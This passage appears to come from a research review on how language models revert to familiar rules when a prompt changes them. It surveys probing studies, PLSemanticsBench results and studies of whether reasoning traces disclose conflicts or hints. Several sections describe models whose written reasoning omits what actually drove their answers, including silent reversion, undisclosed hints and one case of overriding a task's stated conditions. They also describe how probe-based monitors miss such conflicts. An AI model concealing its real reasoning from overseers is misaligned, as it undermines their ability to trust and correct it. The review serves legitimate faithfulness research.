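GPT-4's cipher answers suggested that it had a second path to the answer that bypassed the letters it had written. Prabhakar and colleagues could only infer this from which answers were right. Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for such paths directly. So far they have mostly studied ordinary arithmetic and conflicting facts, and only occasionally changed rules.

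### Probes and interventions

A language model passes each token through a few dozen layers. At each layer, the model represents the token as a long list of numbers called activations. Components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something from a model's activations. For example, researchers could train a probe to predict whether a sum is in base 9 or base 10. If the probe works on new sums, the activations contain information about the base. But the model may not use that information to calculate its answer, and the probe may have learned only to detect the words "base 9" in the prompt.

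Interventions test whether the model uses a component. Researchers switch the component off or replace its values with those from another prompt, then check whether the answer changes. If inserting values from a decimal sum changed a correct 62 to 61, that component probably helped the model follow the stated rule.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They approximated parts of the network with a more readable model made of 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable property, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features led to an answer, then tested many of these explanations by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

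"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that the model used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59. One estimated the size of the answer by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get a sum near 92. The other added the final digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ended in 5. Together these gave 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer exchange and found the same features as before. According to them, the model learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text but learned to add by a different process, so its description need not match its method.

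A fluent description of a procedure is therefore weak evidence that the model used it. But the model gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation, unlike a reasoning trace, could not have contributed to the answer. The researchers also didn't change any rule. The schoolbook method and the two routes both add in decimal, so the model misdescribed its method but not the rule it followed. One example also doesn't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their method on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

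The last-digit route suggests how decimal addition could carry over into another task. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text with no plus sign. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers swapped it for the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998. If a model used a feature like this for the units digit of 25 + 36 in base 9, it would get 1 instead of 2. This is only a guess, because the researchers traced only decimal sums.

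### Written products that the answer bypassed

In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied the steps that models write before the answer. They had three small models multiply two-digit numbers by writing two partial products and adding them. For 47 × 36, the partial products are 282 and 1,410, which add up to 1,692.

To test whether a model added the written numbers, the researchers changed one of them by up to nine. If 282 became 285, a model that added the written numbers would give 1,695, while one that recalled the answer would still give 1,692. They used the results to train a probe on the activations just before the model wrote the total. The table shows the probe's classifications as percentages of all problems, alongside each model's accuracy.

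| Model | Products add up to the total, and the model used them | Products add up to the total, but the model did not use them | Products do not add up to the total | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.2 | 7.9 | 79.9 | 34.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.4 | 23.6 | 18.1 | 76.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 54.4 | 15.8 | 29.8 | 62.9 |

In 23% to 39% of the traces with correct arithmetic, depending on the model, the model apparently recalled the answer instead of adding the written products. The true share may be lower, because a model that tried to add the written numbers but got the new total wrong was counted as recalling the answer. Across the study's tasks, the probes were also wrong on about 9% to 17% of new examples.

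Bypassing the steps does little harm in ordinary multiplication, where a recalled answer is often right. It could do more harm under a changed rule, because the easiest answer to recall would usually be the one for the default rule. Hong and colleagues did not test this.

### The usual sum, plus one

Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, did use a changed rule. Their prompts contained sums such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, followed by 3 + 3. The intended answer is 7, the usual sum plus one. The model had to infer the rule from the examples, and it answered without writing any steps.

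All six models tested could do this to some extent, and they improved with more examples. The researchers looked most closely at Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers with 16 attention heads in each. With sixteen examples, it got 86% of single-digit problems right.

They ran each problem twice, once after ordinary examples and once after the altered ones. They then moved the values of individual components from the ordinary run into the altered run. Let D be the model's score for the usual answer, 6, minus its score for the altered answer, 7. They measured the effect of a replacement as

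r = (D_replaced − D_altered) / (D_altered − D_usual).

If r is 0, the replacement made no difference. If r is −100%, the model favoured 6 as strongly as it did after ordinary examples. For example, if D were 5 in the ordinary run, −3 in the altered run and −1 after the replacement, r would be 2/(−8), or −25%. One head, in layer 39, had a measured r of −27% by itself.

Ye and colleagues propose that the model first computes the usual sum. One group of attention heads detects the difference when an example gives 3 instead of the expected 2. When the model reaches the new problem, a second group, which they call function induction heads, attends to the examples and adds the "+1". A third group, in the last two layers, seems to combine the results.

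When the researchers replaced the values of six function induction heads with those from the ordinary run, Gemma gave the usual sum every time. Replacing six random heads had little effect. They also converted the activations at each layer into provisional scores for the two answers. The scores in the two runs began to differ markedly only after layer 25, which supports the idea that the adjustment comes late. The researchers acknowledge that the components they identified don't fully account for the behaviour.

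### What happened in base 8

The same six heads also contributed to base-8 addition. In Gemma's prompts, each problem followed 32 examples of two-digit sums in base 8, again without a stated rule. Depending on the units column, the base-8 answer matches the decimal one, differs only in the last digit or differs in both digits. The researchers tested 100 problems of each kind.

| Example | Decimal answer | Base-8 answer | Correct in base 8 | Gave the decimal answer |
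|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 + 16 | 76 | 76 | 93 | 93 |
| 13 + 35 | 48 | 50 | 16 | 68 |
| 25 + 16 | 41 | 43 | 14 | 83 |

The 200 problems in the last two rows are diagnostic items. Gemma got 170 of them wrong, and 151 of its wrong answers (89%) were exactly the decimal sum, so ordinary miscounting can explain only a small part of the failure. Wu and colleagues did not report how many wrong answers matched the decimal sum for their own sums in other bases. When Ye and colleagues replaced the values of the six heads, Gemma gave the decimal answer to all 300 problems.

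The prompt never mentioned base 8, so Gemma may have given decimal answers because it hadn't worked out the rule. Ye and colleagues suggest that Gemma could learn to add 2 to a sum but had trouble learning when to do so. In the first row, it changed a digit unnecessarily in seven cases.

### Could reversion be a failed adjustment?

These results suggest a hypothesis about reversion in general. A model might work out the default answer first and then adjust it to fit the stated rule. If the adjustment were missing or too weak, the model would still give the default answer.

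*A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, describes a similar sequence in a task with no changed rule. Asked which month comes six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. Goodfire could change the model's answer by manipulating the internal sum, but it had to amplify the signals to many times their natural size, and it calls its account incomplete.

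The hypothesis could also explain silent reversion without assuming that the model decides to set the rule aside. A model that writes out a sum in base 9 has to produce each digit separately. For 5 + 6, it might draft the last digit as 1, as in decimal, and fail to adjust it to 2. It could still write "in base 9", because it can copy those words from the prompt.

Ye and colleagues did not test a rule stated in words or a model that writes out its steps. A direct test would be to take a base-9 sum that a model got wrong, insert the values of the adjusting heads from a similar sum it got right, and see whether the answer changes from 61 to 62. The hypothesis suits some tasks better than others. Adding one, shifting a letter and converting a sum to base 8 can all start from the usual result. Swapping the knights and bishops in chess changes which moves are possible, so there may be no single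 result to adjust. Ye and colleagues limit their claim to two-step tasks whose second step is some kind of shift.

Alternatively, a model might represent both rules and settle on one late in its computation. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, found this pattern in four small models that had to infer an arithmetic operation from examples, one of which used the wrong operation. Probes detected both operations in the early and middle layers, but a clear preference appeared only in the late layers. When the bad example turned a right answer into a wrong one, its operation explained 81% of the errors in one model and 71% in another. Switching off a few attention heads raised accuracy by more than 10%. Both operations came from the prompt, so the study did not test a default rule against a stated one.

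### Detecting a conflict during reasoning

Researchers can also use probes to look for signs that a model is handling a conflict as it reasons. In *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested three models that take both images and text: R1-Onevision, Ocean-R1 and a reasoning version of Llama 3.2. Some pictures contradicted common sense, such as a boat sailing on desert sand. Some prompts contained text that contradicted the picture, and others suggested false explanations that contradicted general knowledge.

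The researchers collected about 7,500 traces. GPT-5 divided each trace into short claims and labelled each claim as supported or as showing one of the three kinds of conflict. The researchers then trained probes to predict these labels from the activations and scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random claim with a given label above a random claim without it. A linear probe scored 93.2% to 98.8%, depending on the model and the label. For conflicts between the prompt's text and prior knowledge, the kind closest to a changed-rule task, it scored 98.4% to 98.6%.

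The probes did much worse when applied to one token at a time, as a monitor would have to do while the model was writing. They missed 46.6% of conflict tokens and raised false alarms on 11.3% of the others. Conflict tokens made up about 4% to 7% of the traces. If 5% of tokens were conflict tokens, the probes would produce about 27 correct detections and 107 false alarms per 1,000 tokens, so about four in five alarms would be false.

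The study doesn't show how often a model registers a conflict that the probes detect but leaves it out of its trace, as might happen in silent reversion. GPT-5 labelled conflicts by reading the traces, so a labelled conflict is typically a written claim that contradicts the picture, the prompt or general knowledge, whether or not the model comments on the contradiction. One set of prompts also told the models to spell out any conflict between the picture and common sense.

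A model's written reasoning may also reveal little about how it resolved a conflict. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared what models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same factual question under different prompts. The texts were nearly as similar as when the answers agreed (similarity scores of 0.784 and 0.817, respectively), though GPT-4o's reasoning changed noticeably with its answer. The study examined only text, not the models' activations.

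### From conflicting facts to changed rules

Most of this probing work concerns facts, such as who directed a film, and some of it doesn't involve prior knowledge. In *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, for example, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found internal signs of conflict when pieces of evidence in the prompt contradicted each other.

A changed rule differs from a false claim about a film because the model has to apply the rule repeatedly. The model might use base 9 correctly in the units column and fall back on decimal in the next. A probe that detects the false claim may not detect the switch to decimal.

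Hong and colleagues provide some evidence that models handle facts and procedures differently. They rewarded models during training for right answers and for agreement between the trace and the probe. Improvements carried over between questions that combine two facts and questions with a misleading hint, but not between either of these and multiplication. The models mainly changed what they wrote on the first two tasks, while on multiplication they changed how they calculated and more often used the written products.

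A useful probe for reversion must work when every prompt states the same rule. Given only base-9 sums, for example, it must distinguish those the model treated as decimal from those where it followed the stated rule. Otherwise it could succeed by recognising which rule the prompt states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) found a shortcut of this kind in a test of whether models can predict how they will handle a conflict with their own beliefs. Probes given only the model's initial representations of the names involved, and no information about the conflict, did as well as the models or better.

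## 2025 to 2026: Programs and sums whose every step can be checked

Computer programs allow a more exact test of written steps than ReasoningTrap's text-similarity measure, which could only estimate whether a paragraph looked like the usual solution. A researcher can define a small programming language by a list of formal rules, change some of them, and determine whether each step a model writes follows from the rules in the prompt.

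### A language as a list of rules

A running program has a state, usually written σ, which is the list of its variables and their current values. In "small-step" notation, each rule describes one small change to the program or its state. The rule for adding two numbers is roughly

if v₃ = v₁ + v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃.

The plus sign inside the angle brackets is the symbol in the program, the other plus sign is ordinary addition, and the arrow means "becomes". To make + mean subtraction, we change only the sign outside the brackets:

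if v₃ = v₁ − v₂, then ⟨v₁ + v₂, σ⟩ → v₃.

Suppose that x is 7, y is 3, and the program contains the line `z = (x + y);`. Leaving out some bookkeeping, the line now runs as follows:

1. Look up x, which gives 7.
2. Look up y, which gives 3.
3. Apply the rule for + to 7 and 3, which gives 4.
4. Store 4 in z.

A model that falls back on ordinary addition will write 10 at step 3, and it can do so while naming the right rule:

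> *Invented trace.* Look up x and get 7. Look up y and get 3. Apply the supplied rule for +, which subtracts the second number, and get 10. Store 10 in z.

This is a silent reversion. A simple program can catch it by applying the named rule to 7 and 3 and comparing the result with the 10 the model wrote. The same check passes the last step, which correctly stores that 10, so it identifies the exact step where the trace departs from the rule.

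### PLSemanticsBench

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a test of this kind, PLSemanticsBench, in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. It uses a pared-down version of the C programming language. The prompt contains the rules for the whole language, whereas the 2023 test that swapped Python's `len` and `print` changed two names in a language the models already knew. The prompt gives either 78 rules in small-step notation or 36 in K, a notation with coarser steps. The researchers told the models to use only these rules and to assume they were correct, so a model had little reason to treat a strange rule as a typo.

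They altered the language in two ways. In the swapped version, + and − exchange meanings, as do * and /, < and >, and "equal" and "not equal". In the new-symbol version, letters from the rarely seen Caucasian Albanian script replace the operators and keywords.

A model has to take the symbols' meanings from the prompt in both versions, but only the swapped symbols have a usual meaning that competes with the stated one. If a model does much worse with swapped symbols than with new ones, the usual meaning is probably interfering. If it does equally badly with both, it more likely has trouble following unfamiliar rules in general.

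The researchers set three tasks:

- **Final state:** give the value of every variable when the program ends.
- **Rule selection:** list, in order, the rules needed to run one statement. The researchers edited the statements so that the model hardly had to keep track of changing variables.
- **Full trace:** write out every rule the program uses, with the value of every variable after each step.

They also used three sets of programs. The first has 162 human-written programs with a median length of 19 lines, in which the researchers replaced meaningful variable names with random ones. The second has 165 competition solutions that a language model translated from C++, with a median of 106 lines. The third has 165 programs from a fuzzer, a tool that generates random programs to test software, with a median of 794 lines.

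In a comprehension check, the eleven models matched formal rules to plain-English descriptions, and the wrong options were similar rules. Most models scored close to 100% in every version, and the two weakest scored 80% to 90% on the harder half. The models could generally read the notation, but each question covered only one rule and required no calculation.

### Swapped symbols against new ones

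The table gives the percentage of human-written programs for which each model got the whole final state right. The two DeepSeek models are Llama and Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on reasoning from R1.

| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: new | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (2024), no written steps | 26 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
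| GPT-4o mini (2024), written steps | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024), no written steps | 29 | 4 | 12 | 25 | 5 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024), written steps | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B (2025) | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B (2025) | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| QwQ 32B (2025) | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini (2025) | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
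| GPT-5-mini (2025) | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

In their abstract, Thimmaiah and colleagues report scores of up to 90% under the standard rules and drops of as much as 40 to 60 points. But in their tables, four models scored 98% or more under those rules, and DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell from 95% to 3% when the symbols were swapped.

A high score under the standard rules doesn't show that a model used the rules in the prompt, because it may already know what the symbols mean. GPT-5-mini scored 100% with no rules in the prompt. The altered versions do test whether models use the supplied rules, and in those every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse with swapped symbols than with new ones. The clearest case is DeepSeek-Llama 70B, which scored 2% with swapped symbols. A general inability to follow supplied rules can't explain that score,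 because the model scored 58% with new symbols, which it had to learn from the prompt.

Written steps widened the gap between the standard rules and both altered versions. In K notation, they raised GPT-4o mini's score from 26% to 78% under the standard rules and from 8% to 38% with new symbols, but its score with swapped symbols fell from 6% to 2%. We would expect this pattern if the model used the symbols' usual meanings in its written steps, because careful calculation would then lead it more reliably to the wrong answer.

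The partial scores, which measure the share of variables a model got right, show the same pattern. Under the standard rules, written steps raised the four conventional models' scores from 61–71% to 82–89%. With swapped symbols, their scores stayed between 28% and 39%, with or without steps. Some variables probably end with the same value under both sets of meanings, such as one that the program sets to 5 and never changes. A model that always used the usual meanings would get those variables right and most of the others wrong, however well it calculated.

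This is still indirect evidence of reversion, because the scores don't separate wrong values that the standard rules would produce from other wrong values. Researchers could easily count the former by running each program under the standard rules and comparing the resulting value of each variable with the model's answer.

The notation also affected scores. With the same swap and the same programs, QwQ 32B scored 71% in K notation and 7% in small-step notation. o3-mini did better in small-step notation, scoring 63% against 41% in K notation. Scores varied by less than two points between repeated runs, too little to explain these gaps. A model's tendency to fall back on a familiar meaning evidently depends on how the prompt presents the new one, so a single score can't summarize it.

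Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to be an exception, but only on shorter programs. On the long random programs, it scored 69% under the standard rules in both notations, 47% to 49% with new symbols, and 26% to 39% with swapped symbols. GPT-5-mini scored 51% to 55% under the standard rules, 23% with new symbols, and 14% to 17% with swapped ones. A long program gives a model more chances to revert to the usual meaning, and a single such error can make the final state wrong.

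A model may split each rare letter into several tokens, which could lower its scores regardless of whether the symbols are unfamiliar. When the researchers tried symbols that each take up one token, GPT-4o mini's scores fell by one to three points instead of rising, so the length of the symbols was not the main problem.

### Choosing the rule and applying it

Swapping the symbols lowered scores far less when models only had to choose rules. In small-step notation, QwQ 32B chose the right sequence of rules for 49% of statements in the standard version and 44% in the swapped one. The swap had lowered its score on the final-state task by 91 points.

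In small-step notation, every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better with new symbols than with swapped ones when choosing rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues attribute the failures on this task to models falling back on the symbols' usual meanings. That may be right for some models in K notation, where o3-mini fell from 93% to 65% with swapped symbols but only to 84% with new ones. It doesn't fit the small-step results, which suggest a more general difficulty with a long, finely divided list of rules. Models also made more mistakes in small-step notation under the standard rules.

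A model could choose the rule for + by finding a plus sign in the prompt, without subtracting. It might then name the right rule and still write 10. The scores are consistent with this, but they come from separate tasks, and some statements, such as variable declarations, need the same rules whatever + means.

The full-trace task requires both the rule and the result at every step. Seven of the eleven models never produced a completely correct trace. These are the percentages for the other four, on the human-written programs:

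| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: new | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 18 | 16 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 19 | 3 | 13 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 14 | 17 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 | 25 | 25 | 32 | 35 | 35 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro got the best score, 35%, under the altered rules and did slightly worse under the standard ones, so its low score has little to do with familiar meanings. A single wrong rule number or value makes the whole trace wrong. The median human-written program has a trace of 20 steps, and a model that got each step right 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete all 20 without error only about 36% of the time. Of these four models, only o3-mini does much worse after the swap, and only in K notation.

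In small-step notation with swapped symbols, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right final state for 98% of the programs. It gave a fully correct trace, the formal record of how a program reaches that state, for only 35%.

These formal traces also differ from the reasoning traces in the rest of this report. The researchers asked for them as the answer, which a reasoning model writes after it has done its reasoning, so a correct formal trace could follow reasoning that took other steps. The required format contains only rule numbers and variable values, so a trace cannot include a statement that the model is setting a rule aside. Checking a trace can show whether its steps obey the rules, but not whether those steps produced the model's answer to the final-state task.

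### Will the program run?

The low trace scores could mean that models fail to apply the rules, or only that they can't sustain a long, exact output. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) therefore set a simpler task, PrEx, in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*. The model has to decide whether a program will run or stop with an error and, if it stops, name the violated rule.

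The researchers started with 491 valid programs from PLSemanticsBench and made five faulty copies of each. The faults were division by zero, a remainder with zero as the divisor, an undeclared variable, `break` outside a loop, and `continue` outside a loop. All the models were open. The table shows their accuracy on the human-written programs in K notation, first without written reasoning and then with it. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B always reasons in writing, so it has only one score.

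| Model | Standard | Swapped | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B (2025) | 61 → 94 | 47 → 76 | 14 → 54 |
| Ministral 3 8B (2025) | 77 → 99 | 66 → 79 | 24 → 77 |
| Ministral 3 14B (2025) | 90 → 99 | 75 → 79 | 32 → 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B (2024) | 64 → 96 | 41 → 74 | 26 → 78 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B (2024) | 70 → 99 | 57 → 81 | 39 → 72 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B (2025) | 99 | 77 | 98 |

Across all models and both notations, the median drop was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 points with new ones. This pattern is the reverse of the one in the final-state results, and it seems to be evidence against the idea that familiar meanings interfere.

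The make-up of the test is a better explanation. Only one of the five faults, division by zero, depends directly on a swapped symbol. Under the swap, `*` means division, so `3045 * 0` is an error that looks like a harmless multiplication. The remainder sign, `break`, `continue` and the rule about undeclared variables all keep their usual meanings. A model that ignored the swap could therefore still judge about five-sixths of the programs (83%) correctly. Familiar meanings don't help in the same way in the new-symbol version, because it also replaces `break` and `continue`. Marinov and colleagues found that the new symbols reduced accuracy most on the faults involving these two keywords.

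The scores fit this explanation well. No model scored above 81% on the human-written programs with swapped symbols in either notation, although several scored 99% under the standard rules and one scored 98% with new symbols. Written reasoning raised Ministral 3 14B's score from 32% to 91% with new symbols, but only from 75% to 79% with swapped symbols. Reasoning apparently helped it learn what the new symbols meant but didn't stop it from treating * as multiplication.

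Marinov and colleagues also report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and they suspect a bias toward standard division. This drop comes close to a count of reversions, since a model that gave * its usual meaning would answer "the program runs". But DeepSeek-Qwen 32B scored 71% with swapped symbols in small-step notation, well below 83%, so it must also have made mistakes that this bias doesn't explain.

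The researchers then read the responses to the shortest human-written programs that their three best models got wrong. One program sets `ans` to 0 and then calculates `156 % ans`, the remainder when 156 is divided by zero. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B identified the fault correctly but cited rule 24, which concerns minus signs in front of numbers, instead of rule 23. This counted as an error.

A strict check of rule numbers alone can therefore fail a response with sound reasoning, and it would also pass the trace that cites the right rule for + but gives 10. To distinguish reversion to a familiar rule from a wrong citation, a checker has to compare the value at each step as well as the rule cited.

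### Sums in base 7 and other bases

Sums in unusual bases also have steps that anyone can check. Nguyen and colleagues published parts of several models' responses to 66 + 50 in base 7. The right answer is 146, while decimal addition gives 116, which is also a valid base-7 number.

One response worked in columns, adding 6 and 5 to get eleven, splitting that into one seven and four left over, then writing 4 and carrying 1. Another included a remark that base 7 isn't the usual system. It converted the numbers to 48 and 35 in decimal, added them to get 83, and converted the total back to 146 in base 7. This is a real example of the legitimate detour described in the first section. These examples show what a trace that follows the rule can look like, but not how often models write one.

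Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight open reasoning models from 2025 in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* The models added and multiplied numbers of one to ten digits in base 7 and base 10, with 50 problems for each combination and 32 attempts at each problem. For every base-10 addition problem, at least one attempt succeeded. In base-7 multiplication, all 32 attempts failed on 40% of the problems, averaged over the models and lengths.

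A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model failed to solve 6% of the three-digit multiplications in base 7, but 74% of the four-digit ones. As with GPT-4's longer sums in 2023, this suggests that the failures came more from mistakes building up over a calculation than from a fixed habit of using decimal. However, the limit of 10,240 tokens per attempt may also have cut some calculations short.

The repeated attempts provide another clue. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model got 8% of three-digit base-7 additions right on the first attempt, but solved 98% of them at least once in 32 attempts. If each attempt at each problem had an independent 8% chance of success, we would expect

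1 − 0.92³² ≈ 0.93,

or 93%. The model could evidently carry out base-7 addition but did so unreliably, and the failures were not confined to a particular group of sums. It may have slipped into decimal on some attempts and miscounted on others. Liu and colleagues scored the final answers without tracing the errors to either cause.

DeepSeek's 14-billion-parameter model got 14% of six-digit multiplication problems in base 7 right on the first attempt. By the same calculation, it should have solved about 99% of them within 32 attempts. But it solved 84%, so some problems must have been much harder for it than others.

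Several larger models from 2025 also worked on the changed-base problems that Wu and colleagues had created. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning*, scored the outcomes by F1, a measure that penalises both missing and incorrect items. The scores, out of 100, were:

| Model (all 2025) | Outcome score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.7 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 80.9 |
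| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 63.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 52.4 |

GPT-5's score isn't directly comparable with the 38.6% that GPT-4 scored in base 9 in 2023, though it is much higher. The newer scores cover the whole arithmetic set, and the researchers turned each problem into a cause-and-effect exercise that supplied the variables and the links between them. This format may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro did so much worse here than with swapped symbols in short programs. The scores also count only whether answers were right, so we can't tell from them how many of the wrong answers were decimal sums.

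### Where current models stand

All the scores above are from 2024 and 2025 models, so they are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro already followed swapped symbols almost perfectly in programs of about 20 lines, so training on ordinary code does not inevitably make a model revert to the familiar rules on short programs. Its much lower scores on programs of several hundred lines suggest that longer tasks would be a more informative test of newer models.

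## 2025 to 2026: How often traces disclose a conflict

A model can state in an ordinary reasoning trace that it is setting a rule aside, which it cannot do in the formal traces of PLSemanticsBench. How often does a model state this when it falls back on the default rule?

No published study appears to have counted how often traces disclose a conflict between the familiar rule and the changed one. Researchers would have to collect traces from a changed-rule task, find those in which the model reverts to the familiar rule, and separate the ones that mention the conflict from the ones that don't. The evidence is indirect, and most of it comes from experiments with false documents, hints that change a model's answer, or reasoning that researchers have altered.

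Mukhopadhyay and colleagues came closest to measuring disclosure, using altered puzzles. They had GPT-4o check 50 solutions by five open models sentence by sentence and label the faulty steps. Depending on the model, 18% to 22% of the faulty premises misrepresented the puzzle's clues, and 21% to 23% were assumptions that the puzzle did not support. A step that silently reverted to the familiar rule would probably fall into the first group, and one that announced it was overriding the changed rule into the second. But the labels don't show whether a solution acknowledged the change, and GPT-4o agreed with human annotators only 71% of the time.

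Models sometimes openly override a task's stated conditions in their written reasoning. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025), which introduced ReasoningTrap, reports a case in which a model concluded in its written reasoning that the "permanently infertile" rabbits were only temporarily infertile. One example doesn't show how common such overrides are.

### When a document contradicts what the model knows

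The most direct measurements of disclosure involve conflicts over facts. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave models documents that contradicted something the models knew, and checked whether the models mentioned the contradiction.

They started with 150 multiple-choice questions on health, psychology and economics. They kept the 86 that had a plausible wrong option and that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without any document. A language model that was not told which option was right then wrote a confident document supporting the wrong one. One question describes a man with a stab wound to the chest and very low blood pressure. The right next step is to drain the fluid around his heart, but the document recommends draining the space around his lungs.

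The five models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-27B. In the first experiment, each model read a document and a question, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and chose an answer. The researchers also used two older collections of conflicting documents. A sixth model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged the reasoning trace and the justification separately. It counted a conflict as flagged only if the text explicitly noted a tension between the document's main claim and what the tested model already knew.

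Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. The models chose the document's answer more often than not in every collection except one, whose claims openly contradict common knowledge and seem easier to resist. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts much more often than the other four models.

Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen flagged the conflict substantially more often in the trace than in the justification, so someone who read only the justification would have missed many of the warnings. Claude flagged far more conflicts in the justification than in the trace. The kind of trace available may explain part of this difference. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excludes closed models from its experiments because their full reasoning isn't public. Luo and colleagues may therefore have scored a summary of Claude's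 reasoning that left out mentions of the conflict.

Every model was much more likely to keep its original answer when its justification flagged the conflict. In the most common failure, which Luo and colleagues call "silent adoption", the model follows the document without comment. Three of the models often noted the conflict only in the trace, so a silent justification doesn't show that the model failed to register the conflict at all, as Luo and colleagues suggest. Flagging and resisting may be linked because noticing a conflict helps a model resist the document, or because a model that has already settled on its own answer has to explain why it disagrees.

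In the second experiment, the models had to use the documents for a realistic purpose, such as expanding someone's study notes or updating an emergency department's protocol. They flagged nearly all the conflicts in the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of those in the most plausible ones. The same five models rated the documents' plausibility, so the ratings may not match an expert's.

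If changed rules work the same way, a model might comment on a plus sign that means subtraction but not on a switch from base 10 to base 9. This is a guess, because the documents contained claims about the world, while a changed rule in a prompt is an instruction.

### Why a false document is not a changed rule

In these experiments the document was wrong and the model's prior knowledge was right. In a changed-rule task the stated rule is binding, and prior knowledge leads to the wrong answer. The same behaviour can therefore be a failure in one setting and correct in the other:

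| What the model does | With a false document | With a changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the prompt without comment | Silent adoption | Correct answer |
| Follows the prompt and notes the conflict | Adopts a claim it has questioned | Correct answer with a harmless remark |
| Keeps to prior knowledge and admits it | Best outcome | Announced override |
| Keeps to prior knowledge without comment | Right answer, but no warning to the reader | Silent reversion |

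Luo and colleagues concentrate on the first two rows, which contain the failures in their setting. The last row corresponds to silent reversion, which hardly looks like a failure when the document is false. Their figure of about a third does not measure the share of reversions that would be visible in a trace.

In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed how much a model's answer depends on which source the prompt favours. Five models read a document containing a false sentence about a well-documented fact, such as who directed a film. When told to answer only from the document, the models gave its answer almost every time. When told to use their own knowledge, they still gave that answer in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

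A changed-rule prompt resembles the first instruction, which models seem to follow almost perfectly when they only have to repeat one fact. A general tendency to reject odd premises therefore probably doesn't explain why they revert to familiar rules.

In the same experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time when it read the sentence and then the question, but 85.1% of the time when it had already given its own answer earlier in the conversation. A trace that begins by working out the usual answer could have a similar effect on what comes after it, though the experiments did not test this.

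### Do traces mention the hint that changed the answer?

A second group of studies plants a hint in the prompt and checks whether the trace mentions it. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, asked models general-knowledge questions without a hint and then with one, such as the statement that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model switched to D, a judge model checked whether the trace indicated that the professor's opinion had influenced the answer. Only repeating the opinion did not count.

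The table shows the percentage of switched answers whose traces disclosed a conflict. The last column gives the best result among the conventional models tested.

| Hint | Qwen reasoning model (QwQ) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best conventional model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A professor's opinion | 47 | 68 | 59 | 13 |
| A black square beside one option, as in the solved examples | 17 | 35 | 25 | 3 |
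| A long argument for one option | 16 | 47 | 34 | 2 |
| A wrong answer inserted as the model's own earlier reply | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

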